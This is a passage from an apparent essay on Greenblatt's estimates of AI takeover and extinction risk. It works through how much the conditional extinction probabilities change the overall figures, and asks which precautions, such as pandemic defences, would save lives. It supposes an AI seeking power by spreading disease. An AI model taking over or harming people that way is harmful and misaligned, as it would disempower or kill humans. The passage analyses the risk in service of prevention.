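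The numbers are still useful for identifying which disagreements matter. If there is a 22% chance of a takeover, Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction if a takeover happens gives an overall extinction risk of 5.5%. Someone who thinks 95% of takeovers would end in extinction gets 21%. Greenblatt doubts that a difference of this size should change what most people do, because a takeover would permanently disempower humanity even if nobody died.

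That seems right for someone deciding whether to try to prevent a takeover, but the causes of death matter to someone choosing other precautions. Greenblatt notes that measures could save many people even if they fail to stop AIs from taking over. Better defences against pandemics, for example, might save millions of lives if an AI tried to win power by spreading disease, but they would not help if the planet were becoming too hot to live on.
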